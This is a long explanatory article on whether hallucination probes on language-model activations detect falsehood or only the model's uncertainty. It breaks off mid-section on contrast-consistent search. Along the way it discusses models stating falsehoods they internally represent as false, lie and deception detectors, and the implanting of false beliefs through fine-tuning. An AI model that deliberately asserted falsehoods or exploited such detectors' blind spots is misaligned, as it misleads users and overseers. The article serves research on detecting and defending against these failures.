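# Does a hallucination probe detect falsehood or only the model's own uncertainty?

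## What is a hallucination probe, and what kinds of false answer must it tell apart?

A hallucination probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and estimates whether what the model is writing is false. When language models "hallucinate," they write false statements, such as wrong dates and invented court cases, as fluently as true ones. Looking up every statement is slow and expensive. A probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway, and it can flag a likely falsehood while the model is still writing its answer.

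A model may write something false because it has learned the wrong fact, because it has learned nothing and is guessing, or because its instructions or training make it give a false answer even though it has a true one. Kim, Gal and colleagues found in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) that much of the research calls all three "hallucination". A probe could respond to one of them and miss the others, so it is hard to say what its alarm means.

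### From activations to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". The model turns each token in the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of processing steps called layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The model then uses the last token's vector at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, giving "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. It picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

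An activation, or hidden state, is the vector for one token at one layer. Activations are big. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) collects 29 of them for every question, one per layer at the question's last token, and each holds 2,048 numbers. A linear probe turns one such vector h into a single score:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

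The probe multiplies each entry of h by its weight in w, sums the products, adds the constant b and applies the sigmoid function, which maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation has only two entries, h = (2, −1), and training has produced w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is 0.82, so the probe gives an 82% chance that the output is false. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged. The probe never receives the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

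Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Their probe reads activations 95% of the way through the model's layers and scores every token the model writes. A name or date gets the score of its highest-scoring token. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* instead reads the activation at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. A probe there can respond only to how the model has processed the question, not to a particular answer.

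The training labels determine what p in the formula is the probability of. Obeso and colleagues had models write long factual answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet check them using web search. Claude picked out names, dates, citations and similar items and marked each as supported, not supported, or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two categories as hallucinated. These labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. When the team planted 904 errors in passages paraphrased from Wikipedia, the procedure found 729 of them, but it also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. Answers to short trivia questions are easier to label because each question comes with a reference answer. In both cases, the label records whether the text is factually correct, not why the model wrote it.

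Other probes use the same formula with different training labels. Researchers train truth probes on ready-made true and false statements, and lie probes on honest and dishonest responses. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses a measure of the model's own uncertainty as the label. That label doesn't depend on whether the model's answer is correct, so the probe is designed to detect uncertainty.

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples, so researchers test it on examples it was not trained on. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* splits its questions into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, rotating so that each part is used once for testing. A tougher test uses a different kind of question from those in training. Obeso and colleagues tested their probes on medical prompts and mathematics problems that they had not used in training. In *Detecting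 hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained what is effectively a hallucination probe, a classifier that predicts from a model's final hidden state whether its answer is correct. Its performance fell when the training and test questions came from different datasets. Even a probe that passes such tests shows only that the information can be read from the model's internal state, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* points out that whether the model uses that information is a separate question.

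### Scores for detectors and scores for uncertainty

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC (also AUC), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen false output above a randomly chosen true one. Suppose a probe gives two false answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The false answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one false and one true answer (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

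AUROC measures only ranking. Using a probe also requires picking a threshold and accepting some false alarms, so papers report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. If a probe flags 10 of 100 true statements and 65 of 100 false ones, its recall at a 10% false-alarm rate is 65%. Obeso and colleagues got about this recall from a linear probe on long factual answers by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. The probe's AUROC was 0.87, but at this threshold it missed about a third of the false items.

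A probe's score also depends on which tokens it reads. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), probes on Mistral-7b-Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.76 on trivia questions when they read the end of the question, and 0.85 when they read the tokens of the answer itself.

Uncertainty has its own measures, and they need no probe. The simplest is token entropy, which describes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

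H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the possible tokens

If the model puts 97% on one token and 3% on another, the entropy is 0.13. If it puts 50% on each, the entropy is 0.69. With four equally likely tokens, the entropy is 1.39.

Token entropy can be high even when a model is sure of its answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" begin with different tokens, so a model that might use either looks uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem with semantic entropy. They ask the model the same question ten times, sampling tokens at random from the likely ones, and group two answers together if each logically implies the other. Then they compute the entropy over the groups. Their standard version weights the answers by their probabilities, but a simpler version that counts them performs about as well.

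Suppose someone asks a model ten times when the bakery in a small town closes on Saturdays. Six answers mean noon, three mean one o'clock and one means four o'clock. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if they all had different meanings. Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, "1998" and "1 October 1998" were put in different groups, so the method rated a model as uncertain even though it had the launch date of a television service right.

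### Three ways to be wrong

An **uncertain guess** is a false answer given when the model has no settled answer, so its answers vary across repeated samples. The bakery question is a typical example. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one, though only the random seed changed.

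A model that has learned the popular myth that shaving makes hair grow back thicker will say so when asked. This is a **confident false belief**, a false answer that the model gives consistently and that nothing in its behaviour contradicts.

Finally, a model tells a **known falsehood** when it believes X and says not-X (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*). If a developer has told the model to say that the sky on a clear day is green, "green" is a known falsehood only if the model still represents the sky as blue. A model trained to say "green" might have come to believe it, or might have picked up a reflex with no belief behind it. A known falsehood is a lie if the point is to mislead, though usage varies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the source of the green sky example, calls any false statement a lie if the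 model believes it to be false.

The three errors can look identical on the page. The easiest way to distinguish them is to ask each question again. Over ten samples, the shaving question gets "yes" every time, while the bakery question gets a range of closing times. The result for the sky question depends on the instruction. If told to say green, the model answers "green" all ten times. If told only to avoid the truth, it may answer green, red and purple, and its semantic entropy rises sharply even though it has the correct answer.

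Papers choose their own thresholds for how much agreement counts as confidence. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial questions, requires eight identical answers out of eight. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* classes an error as "consistently incorrect" if the same wrong answer makes up at least half of thirty samples, but fifteen out of thirty is weak evidence of confidence. Results about "confident errors" from different papers therefore concern somewhat different errors.

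Rephrasing is a stricter test than resampling. The model should repeat the shaving myth however the question is worded, but its answer about the bakery changes and may happen to be correct. Kim and colleagues use this difference to sort errors. They ask a model each question in up to thirty wordings and treat the knowledge as accessible if any wording gets a correct answer. The sorting becomes fairly stable after about ten wordings. The criterion is generous. Among the errors that some rewording fixed, the typical question got a correct answer in only 17% of its wordings with one model and 13% with another, and some of those correct answers could be luck.

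Kim and colleagues also tried giving the models a way out. In one condition the instructions only ever asked for an answer. In the other, one of the instructions added that the model should say "I don't know" if uncertain. Among the questions that the models got wrong, the share of errors that stayed wrong and committed under every wording fell from 36% to 4%, while the share with expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. So most of what had looked like firm error was guessing by a model that nobody had allowed to abstain. The 4% probably undercounts confident false beliefs, since a single "I don't know" in any wording was enough to move a question that never got a correct answer. But the drop is so large that persistence under rephrasing cannot by itself establish a belief. (Confusingly, Kim and colleagues call the persistent errors "confabulations", and Farquhar and colleagues use the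 same word for the arbitrary ones.)

A challenge such as "Are you sure? That's wrong" should make a model that is guessing change its answer and a model with a false belief defend it. The challenge does little for the sky question, because a model instructed to maintain a falsehood will also defend its answer. Cooney and colleagues include that instruction in half of their lie-inducing prompts. Such a model also won't choose "I don't know" when offered it, and will keep answering "green" however the question is reworded. Within the conversation, a known falsehood that the model maintains consistently can therefore look just like a confident false belief. The difference shows when someone asks what color the sky is in a new conversation without the instruction, and the model answers "blue".

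A model can give a false answer despite knowing the correct one, even without an instruction or a motive to do so. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model consistently gets right when asked directly but gets wrong, sometimes with high certainty, in another prompt setting that calls for the same fact. Similarly, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, though they know that it was Noah. To check for this knowledge, Simhi and colleagues adjusted the models' activations during the answer. This removed up to 22% of such errors and less than 8% of the errors where the model lacked the fact. That supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, but a fact stored in the network may not be active at the moment of the error. If it isn't, the activations may contain nothing that conflicts with the false answer.

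### What "belief" means here

"Belief" here means a pattern in behaviour, whether or not the model experiences anything. A model believes a claim to the extent that it gives the claim consistently across contexts, relies on it when reasoning about other things, and maintains it when challenged. Smith and colleagues use much the same definition, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts what it does.

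We can measure whether language models fit this notion of belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models about the same case in 16 ways. For a patient who might have kidney disease, they would ask for a probability, a decision about testing, or a response to a bet at stated odds. They then tried to predict some of the responses from the others using a single number, the model's inferred degree of belief. This worked well for the most capable models, with scores of roughly 0.8 to 0.95 on a generalised form of AUROC, but much worse for weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether this is what belief fundamentally is. The weaker models' results are a concern for research on probes because much of it, including most of the experiments above, uses fairly small models, for which "the model believes" may be a loose description.

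Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, offer more concrete tests of belief. They trained a model on documents asserting that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). Then they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out. To test whether implanted beliefs were robust, they told models to distrust their training and reason from first principles, or had a second model argue against the false claim for four turns. They also tested whether a linear probe classifies the implanted claim the way it classifies true statements. An evaluation of a probe must exclude this last test from its definition of belief, because otherwise a probe reading would help determine the belief used to grade the probe.

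These tests can disagree. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to hold that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. The model used the cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when they asked it to criticise a text that stated it. This behaviour could mean that the model believes the cube law and drops it under scrutiny, or that it never believed the law and only acted as if it did because of its training.

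Smith and colleagues think some of this difficulty may never go away. Observers can usually guess an animal's goal, such as food, and infer its beliefs from its actions, but a language model's goals are as uncertain as its beliefs. A chatbot also does little except talk, so when it contradicts itself, there may be no action to show which statement it believes. Its beliefs also shift with the prompt far more than a person's do. Even people's beliefs have imprecise content. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. It is therefore sensible to attribute a confident false belief to a model only where the tests agree, and to leave cases like the cube law unclassified.

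### Three ideal detectors

A perfect falsehood detector would flag any output that is wrong about the world. A perfect uncertainty detector would flag any output for which the model has no settled answer, and a perfect contradiction detector would flag any output that conflicts with what the model internally represents as true. The table shows how each would respond to the three cases and, for comparison, to three kinds of true answer.

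| What the model writes | Falsehood | Uncertainty | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident false belief: "Yes, shaving thickens hair" | Alarm | Silent | Silent |
| Uncertain guess, wrong: "The bakery closes at noon" | Alarm | Alarm | Silent |
| Known falsehood: "The sky is green" | Alarm | Silent | Alarm |
| Uncertain guess, right by luck | Silent | Alarm | Silent |
| True answer that the model believes | Silent | Silent | Silent |
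| True answer that the model represents as false | Silent | Silent | Alarm |

The case in the last row is easy to produce. If we tell the model that believes the shaving myth to lie about shaving, it will give a true answer.

A real probe gives graded scores, so in practice one compares its scores across the kinds of answer. The bakery question does not distinguish a falsehood detector from an uncertainty detector, because both flag the answer. The two differ on the shaving question and on the lucky guess, where an uncertainty detector gives a false alarm. For the sky question, the uncertainty column assumes a detector that measures whether the model has a settled answer. Semantic entropy measures only how much the outputs vary, so it would flag the answer if the model invented a new colour each time.

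## Why can a detector of uncertainty look like a detector of falsehood?

Ordinary test sets contain many questions like the one about the bakery, where the model guesses wrong. A probe trained to label such errors "false" could do so by detecting the model's uncertainty, the subject's obscurity, or the question's difficulty, which all usually accompany falsehood. Statisticians call this an identification problem because several explanations fit the same data.

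Suppose that 80 of 100 false answers are guesses and 20 are confident errors, while 10 of 100 true answers are lucky guesses and 90 are confident. A probe that flags all the guesses and only the guesses correctly classifies 80 of the false answers and 90 of the true ones, for an accuracy of 85%. To catch the 20 confident errors as well, it would have to distinguish them from the 90 confident true answers, and the activations may not differ between the two groups.

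A probe may not even need information about the model to predict its errors. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, studied classifiers that predict an error before the model answers. On one set of questions, Llama-3-8B was mostly right in some subject areas and mostly wrong in others, so a classifier could do well just by recognising the subject. The format of a question also helps a classifier, because questions that offer two choices are easier to get right by luck than open ones. Some answer keys are also incomplete. One lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so other correct answers count as hallucinations, and a classifier can learn which kinds of question have bad keys. Seo and colleagues estimated how much of a classifier's performance comes from the question alone, subtracted it, and found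 that existing methods rely heavily on that part.

### How one score hides the confident errors

AUROC compares random pairs of one false and one true output. Suppose that a share g of the false outputs are guesses and the rest are confident errors. A randomly drawn false output is a guess with probability g. In that case it beats a random true output with probability A_guess, the AUROC the detector would get if guesses were the only errors. With probability 1 − g it is a confident error, and the chance is A_confident. Adding the two cases gives the mixture rule:

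AUROC = g × A_guess + (1 − g) × A_confident

The rule is exact if both parts use the same true outputs for comparison. Known falsehoods would add a third term of the same form.

A detector can look decent at detecting falsehood overall while doing no better than a coin toss on confident errors. If 80% of the errors are guesses, on which it scores 0.9, and 20% are confident errors, on which it scores 0.5, its overall score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. A pure uncertainty detector does slightly worse than a coin toss on the confident errors because it ranks them below the lucky guesses. On the 200 answers above, the probe that flags exactly the unsettled answers scores 0.95 on the guesses and 0.45 on the confident errors (counting ties as half), and still scores 0.85 overall.

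The share g depends on the questions and the model, not on the detector. Kim and colleagues point out that as models say they are unsure more often, most of the remaining errors are confident ones. If the shares in the first example were swapped, the same detector would fall from 0.82 to 0.58.

### A probe that beats entropy

The hallucination probes of Obeso and colleagues do much better than entropy on long answers. One might expect the two to do about equally well if the probes only measured uncertainty. The team prompted models for long texts on specialised topics, famous people, research literature and landmark court cases, and added some trivia questions. It trained the probes for its two main models on about 25,000 labelled responses.

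In long texts, a whole phrase can be labeled "false" when only part of it is wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". Training therefore begins by grading the probe on every token and gradually shifts to grading it on the highest-scoring token in each phrase. The probe can then learn to flag the digits without also flagging "born in".

Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into the layers below the probe. Unlike a linear probe, adapters change the activations, so this version's better results partly reflect a model that has learned to detect errors. The table gives each method's AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B, with results for short trivia answers and mathematics problems in the last two columns.

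| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probe with adapters caught 72% of the false items in long factual answers at a 10% false-alarm rate, compared with 65% for the linear probe and 39% for semantic entropy. Asking Llama models whether a sentence they had just written contained a hallucination worked badly on long texts, where the AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.68. On trivia, it was above 0.8.

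So the probe has information that these output measures miss, but that information could still be about uncertainty, because semantic entropy is a poor measure of uncertainty in long texts. To compute it, the researchers cut the text off just before a name or date and had the model continue it ten times. After "Her books include", the continuations might name ten real books, and the entropy would be high although the model knows them all. After three sentences about an invented court case, the continuations might all agree with the invention, and the entropy would be low. A probe that measured the model's uncertainty about each fact could easily beat semantic entropy without detecting falsehood as such. The probe could also learn from thousands of labelled examples what sort of item tends to be wrong, while semantic entropy uses no training.

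An AUROC of 0.87 does not show that the probe works on all false items. By the mixture rule, the probe would also score 0.87 if it ranked 74% of the false items above every true item and the other 26% at chance (0.74 × 1 + 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.87).

Label noise makes the result even harder to interpret, because the labels are probably biased towards counting obscure claims as false. The researchers instructed Claude to ignore small technicalities and find "things that the model has clearly bullshitted". They also told it to be sceptical of highly specific or obscure claims and to mark any it could not verify as lacking information, which they then counted as hallucinated. A true but obscure date can therefore be labelled false, and a probe that flags it for being obscure is scored as correct. Relabelling a test sample with a stronger Claude model changed the AUROC by only about 0.01, but the two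 Claude models may well share the same bias.

The trivia test has a different bias. For each question, the researchers sampled five answers and kept the question only if all five were right or all five were wrong. This gives clean labels, but it removes most lucky guesses, which an uncertainty detector would wrongly flag as false. On this test with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, plain token entropy scored 0.94 without using any truth labels, while the linear probe scored 0.92 after being trained on them.

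### Taking the easier signals away

A stricter test compares a probe with everything one could learn without it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) does this for models that judge whether something is correct. The comparison includes the text of the answer, the difficulty of the task and the model's output margin, which is how far its output favours one verdict over the other. The margin accounted for most of the probe's advantage over the stated verdict. The model's outputs contained the right information, but the cut-off between the verdicts was in the wrong place. After any possible correction of the outputs, the probe still added between 0.008 and 0.076 AUROC.

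Question difficulty can also explain much of a probe's apparent success. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether hidden states early in a model's reasoning predict that its answer will be right. Across questions, the hidden states added little to what difficulty already predicted. But they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty is constant. The hidden states must therefore reflect something about the particular attempt, which might be a sign of error or just greater uncertainty on some attempts than others.

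In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the shortcuts from the labels. They put the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained a probe to predict whether that word fits. The two words are equally likely to follow any answer, right or wrong, so length alone doesn't predict the label even if wrong answers tend to be long.

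They trained on trivia questions, with three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, and tested on two other question sets. The new probes beat ordinary ones in five of six such tests, though the scores were modest, at 0.57 to 0.74. On the original trivia questions, the ordinary probes were ahead for two of the three models. That is the pattern one would expect if ordinary probes learn cues specific to their training set. (The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, which may explain part of the difference.)

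However, the balancing only stops a probe from using a cue such as answer length on its own, not from combining it with the added word. A probe can learn that after a long answer, "True" is probably a mismatch and "False" is probably a match, and it can do the same with uncertainty in place of length. The best probes here were small neural networks, which can learn such combinations. Linear probes can use them only if the language model has already computed them, and the best linear probes still reached 0.61 to 0.71 on the trivia questions. This suggests that the activations do encode whether the added word fits, at least according to the model's beliefs, so "True" would fit a wrong answer that the model believes.

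A strong, simple signal is also not enough to show that a probe detects falsehood. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, gave models matched factual and hallucinated texts and computed the difference between the average activations of the two groups. A score based on this one direction reached an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.95 for a full linear probe, and removing the direction cut detection to chance. But the direction for one dataset was roughly at right angles to the direction for another. If all false text shifted the activations in the same way, the two directions should be similar.

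### Probes trained on uncertainty

The most direct way to test how well uncertainty alone can detect falsehood is to train a probe on it. *Semantic Entropy Probes* sampled ten answers to each question and labelled the question "high" or "low" according to their semantic entropy. It then trained a linear probe to predict that label from the activations of a single answer. The trained probe needs no repeated sampling, and a version that uses activations from the end of the question works almost as well.

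The researchers tested whether the probe tracks the model's uncertainty by giving Llama-2-7B trivia questions along with a passage that contained the answer. The passages raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had been trained without such passages.

The researchers then used this probe to detect wrong answers and compared it with a probe trained on correctness. On the kinds of question used in training, the two probes differed on average by less than three points of AUROC (on a scale of 100), in either direction. On new kinds of question, the uncertainty probe scored 2 to 10 points higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Computing semantic entropy from ten fresh samples worked better than either probe but took about ten times as much compute.

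This is the clearest evidence that a probe can get a good average score without detecting falsehood. A probe that has learned nothing about truth matches or beats one trained on truth, because the test consists largely of errors that come with uncertainty. The researchers offer two explanations for the uncertainty probe's advantage on new questions. The model's activations may represent its uncertainty more clearly than they represent agreement with an outside answer key, because uncertainty is a property of the model. Or the correctness probe may have learned which subjects the model is bad at, which doesn't help when the subjects change. Uncertainty probes can take shortcuts as well. On a biomedical set with many yes-or-no questions, the probe scored very highly even from early layers, probably because it recognised the format. Answers to a yes-or-no question can have only a few different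 meanings, so their entropy is usually low.

In *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, Srey, Wu and Luu (2025) use the model's confidence in place of truth labels. They ask Llama-3.1-8B to check a statement step by step and estimate how likely it is to be true. They then train a probe on the activations from the check, using that estimate as the label. On a set of simple true and false statements, the probe classified 90.4% correctly, against 91.3% for the same probe trained on real truth labels. The gap was wider on harder material, with 70.6% against 76.7% for ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions and 68.4% against 77.8% for continuations of Wikipedia articles.

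Unlike semantic entropy, their label records whether the model leans towards true or false as well as how strongly, but it still comes from the model. If the model is sure that shaving thickens hair, the training label for that claim will be close to "true", and the probe will learn not to flag it. This hardly matters on easy statements, because the model's confident judgments about them are nearly always correct.

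### Reading another model's text

Obeso and colleagues also tested probes with adapters from five models on long answers written by the other four. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model. A probe receives the activations of the model processing the text, so it has no access to the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly capture signs of factuality that do not depend on the model.

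Another explanation is that when Mistral reads that someone was "born in 2002", its activations may reflect whether Mistral recognises the fact. The effects of model size fit this explanation better. Probes on larger models did better on text from every model, and all the probes did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models write true things that a smaller model reading the text hasn't learned and so can't easily recognise as correct. A probe that flags whatever the reading model hasn't learned detects that model's uncertainty, not the writing model's. It could catch a false claim that the writing model was confident about if the reading model had learned the correct fact, but it would miss a myth that both models had learned. The size effects aren't conclusive, because larger models also get larger adapters and their errors may be more plausible.

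Models also tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations from that model or from another one reading the same question. The model's own activations gave little or no advantage. On factual questions, they predicted correctness only slightly better than those of an embedding model, which turns text into vectors and doesn't answer questions.

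The three models in the study were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions. If Gemma fails on a question, Llama will probably fail too, so Gemma's activations can predict Llama's errors. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% over the other model's for factual questions and none for mathematics. All the probes did much worse on them than on the full set. So a model's activations do contain some information specific to its own factual knowledge, but most of a probe's score on an ordinary test comes from what makes a question hard for every model.

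Several other detectors use a separate observer model by design, often for a different task. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), the observer reads a source passage followed by a continuation, and a linear probe predicts whether the passage supports the continuation. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), Gupta and Buscaldi tried to find the exact token where a hallucination begins. On text written by the larger Mistral-7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter observer scored 0.242, slightly better than the 0.221 for a detector on Mistral's own activations, where guessing would score 0.005. But the test included only 57 such tokens and a single training run, and Mistral's own activations worked better with simpler classifiers.

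*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses much more data. An observer reads a passage, a question and a response, and a linear probe predicts whether the response contains anything that the passage does not support. On responses from six models, including GPT-4, one probe scored an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89, depending on the observer. Part of that score comes from pooling the six models' responses. The models had error rates between 9% and 56%, so a probe gains from just recognising the output of an error-prone model. For the best observer, the AUROC was 0.894 on the pooled responses but averaged 0.857 when computed for each model separately.

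Observer size hardly mattered in this experiment. A 3-billion-parameter observer came within 0.015 of one with 14 billion. Larger observers had the advantage in Obeso and colleagues' experiment, where the observer had to rely on its own world knowledge. When the passage supplies the evidence, a small model is enough, but it can also accept a false response if the passage contains the same error. Rathmayr and colleagues took probes trained, without a passage, on whether answers to factual questions were correct, and used them to judge whether a passage supported a response. These probes reached only 0.64 to 0.72. They differed in other respects too, such as the layer they read, but the gap remained when the researchers removed the largest of those differences.

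## Could any probe recognise a false belief that the model sincerely holds?

A probe's only input is the model's activations, and a model that has learned a false fact may process it exactly as it processes true ones.

Suppose every document in a model's training data gives 1887 as the year a certain town built its clock tower. In world A that date is correct. In world B the town built the tower in 1878, but an early historian swapped two digits and everyone copied the mistake. The training data is the same in both worlds, so the same training run produces the same model. When asked about the tower, the model computes the same activations and answers "1887" in both worlds. A fixed probe calculates its score from those activations, so it classifies the answer the same way in both worlds and is wrong in one of them.

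A bigger probe or a different layer doesn't help, because nothing in the model differs between the two worlds. Only information from outside the model can distinguish them. A web search could add the town's records to the prompt, which would change the activations. Or the people training the probe could look up the records and label "1887" as false in world B, which would change the probe. But the probe would then only have memorised a correction, and a list of corrections would work just as well.

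### What the argument leaves open

The argument is about a single fact, but AUROC is calculated over many, so a probe can beat chance across a large set of false beliefs without being able to check any of them.

A probe could recognise some sincerely held false beliefs because its training labels carry outside information about the kinds of question the model gets wrong. Suppose a model holds 100 confident beliefs about folk remedies, 30 of them false, and 900 about geography, 10 of them false. A probe that flags every belief about folk remedies and none about geography has an AUROC of 0.84 (counting ties as half), even though the model is sure of every answer. Among the folk remedies alone, its AUROC is 0.5, because it flags them all. Similarly, a probe trained on up-to-date labels could learn that a model's answers about current officeholders are often out of date.

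In general, the best a probe can do is to estimate

p(h) = P(false | h),

the share of answers with activation h that are false. If 2% of the dates that the model recalls in this way are wrong, the ideal score for the clock tower is 2% in both worlds. This is a well-calibrated estimate, but it doesn't amount to recognising the error in world B.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives the example of someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. That person can make good forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions, and these forecasts depend entirely on the uncle but are not what he believes. Similarly, a probe trained on truth labels can learn to reverse a model's verdict on subjects where the model is reliably wrong.

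A probe might also pick up signs of conflicting evidence in the training data. Text about the myth that shaving makes hair grow back thicker includes articles debunking it, and a model that repeats the myth may have learned something from those articles too. False claims probably attract more contradiction than true ones, so signs of conflict would be a useful but fallible warning that a belief is false.

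There is some evidence that a probe can recognise a false belief the model sincerely holds. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* sampled thirty answers to each question and used an error probe to choose among them. For some types of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points. The gains were substantial even on questions where Mistral-7b-Instruct mostly repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. The probe could not select the right answer where it never came up, so the test provides no evidence about the most firmly held errors.

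Another experiment in the same paper suggests that a model's internal states carry only a weak signal of consistent errors. Probes had to pick out one type of response from all the others, including correct ones. Across four models, the AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.90 for questions to which the model gave many different answers, but between 0.59 and 0.67 for consistently wrong answers.

Finally, a model's activations may show how it produced an answer. A model might give Vienna as a composer's birthplace because it has learned the fact, or because the surname sounds Viennese. If answers based on surnames are often wrong, a probe can learn to flag them, though it will also flag the correct ones. A belief that developers implant through extra training might also leave a distinctive trace.

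### Five readings of a "truth direction"

A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe's score rises as an activation moves along it. Researchers who train a probe on true and false statements often call this a truth direction, though it might instead track what the model believes, how likely the text is, what people commonly say, or the answer the model is committed to giving in the current conversation. The table shows how these interpretations differ.

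| Statement | True? | Believed by the model? | Likely text? | Commonly said? | The model's committed answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Paris is not in France" | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Shaving thickens hair" (the model has learned the myth) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Shaving thickens hair" (the model has learned that this is a myth) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
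| "The sky is green" (the model has instructions to say so) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

"Paris is not in France" is likely text because "France" is a very probable word after "Paris is not in". Only a myth that the model has learned separates truth from belief, because the myth is false but the model believes it.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that labelled data will always fit several accounts of what a probe tracks. Researchers need statements that they can label with certainty, so they choose clear, well-known facts. A probe could then do well by tracking "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" or "accepted by the scientific community".

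Their experiments showed that some probes of the time were not tracking truth or belief at all. They rebuilt truth probes that Azaria and Mitchell had designed, using LLaMA 30b, an early open model from Meta. The probes were small neural networks, trained on statements about several topics and tested on another. They classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly. On versions with a "not" added, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%. A probe that tracks whether the words in a sentence belong together would fail in much this way, since "earth" and "sun" go together with or without the "not". (The paper's title has held up. In 2026 Cooney and colleagues concluded that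 lie detectors still can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.)

Levinstein and Herrmann also borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property such as truth. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Because of the third condition, a model's representation of truth can be wrong about shaving if the model sincerely believes the shaving myth, and a probe that reads this representation perfectly will classify the myth as true.

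### Searching for beliefs without labels

If labels bring in what people think, one might try to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on logic instead. They turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and collect the activations for both. From each activation they subtract the average for its group, to remove the obvious difference between "Yes" and "No". A linear probe then gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises the sum of two losses:

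consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

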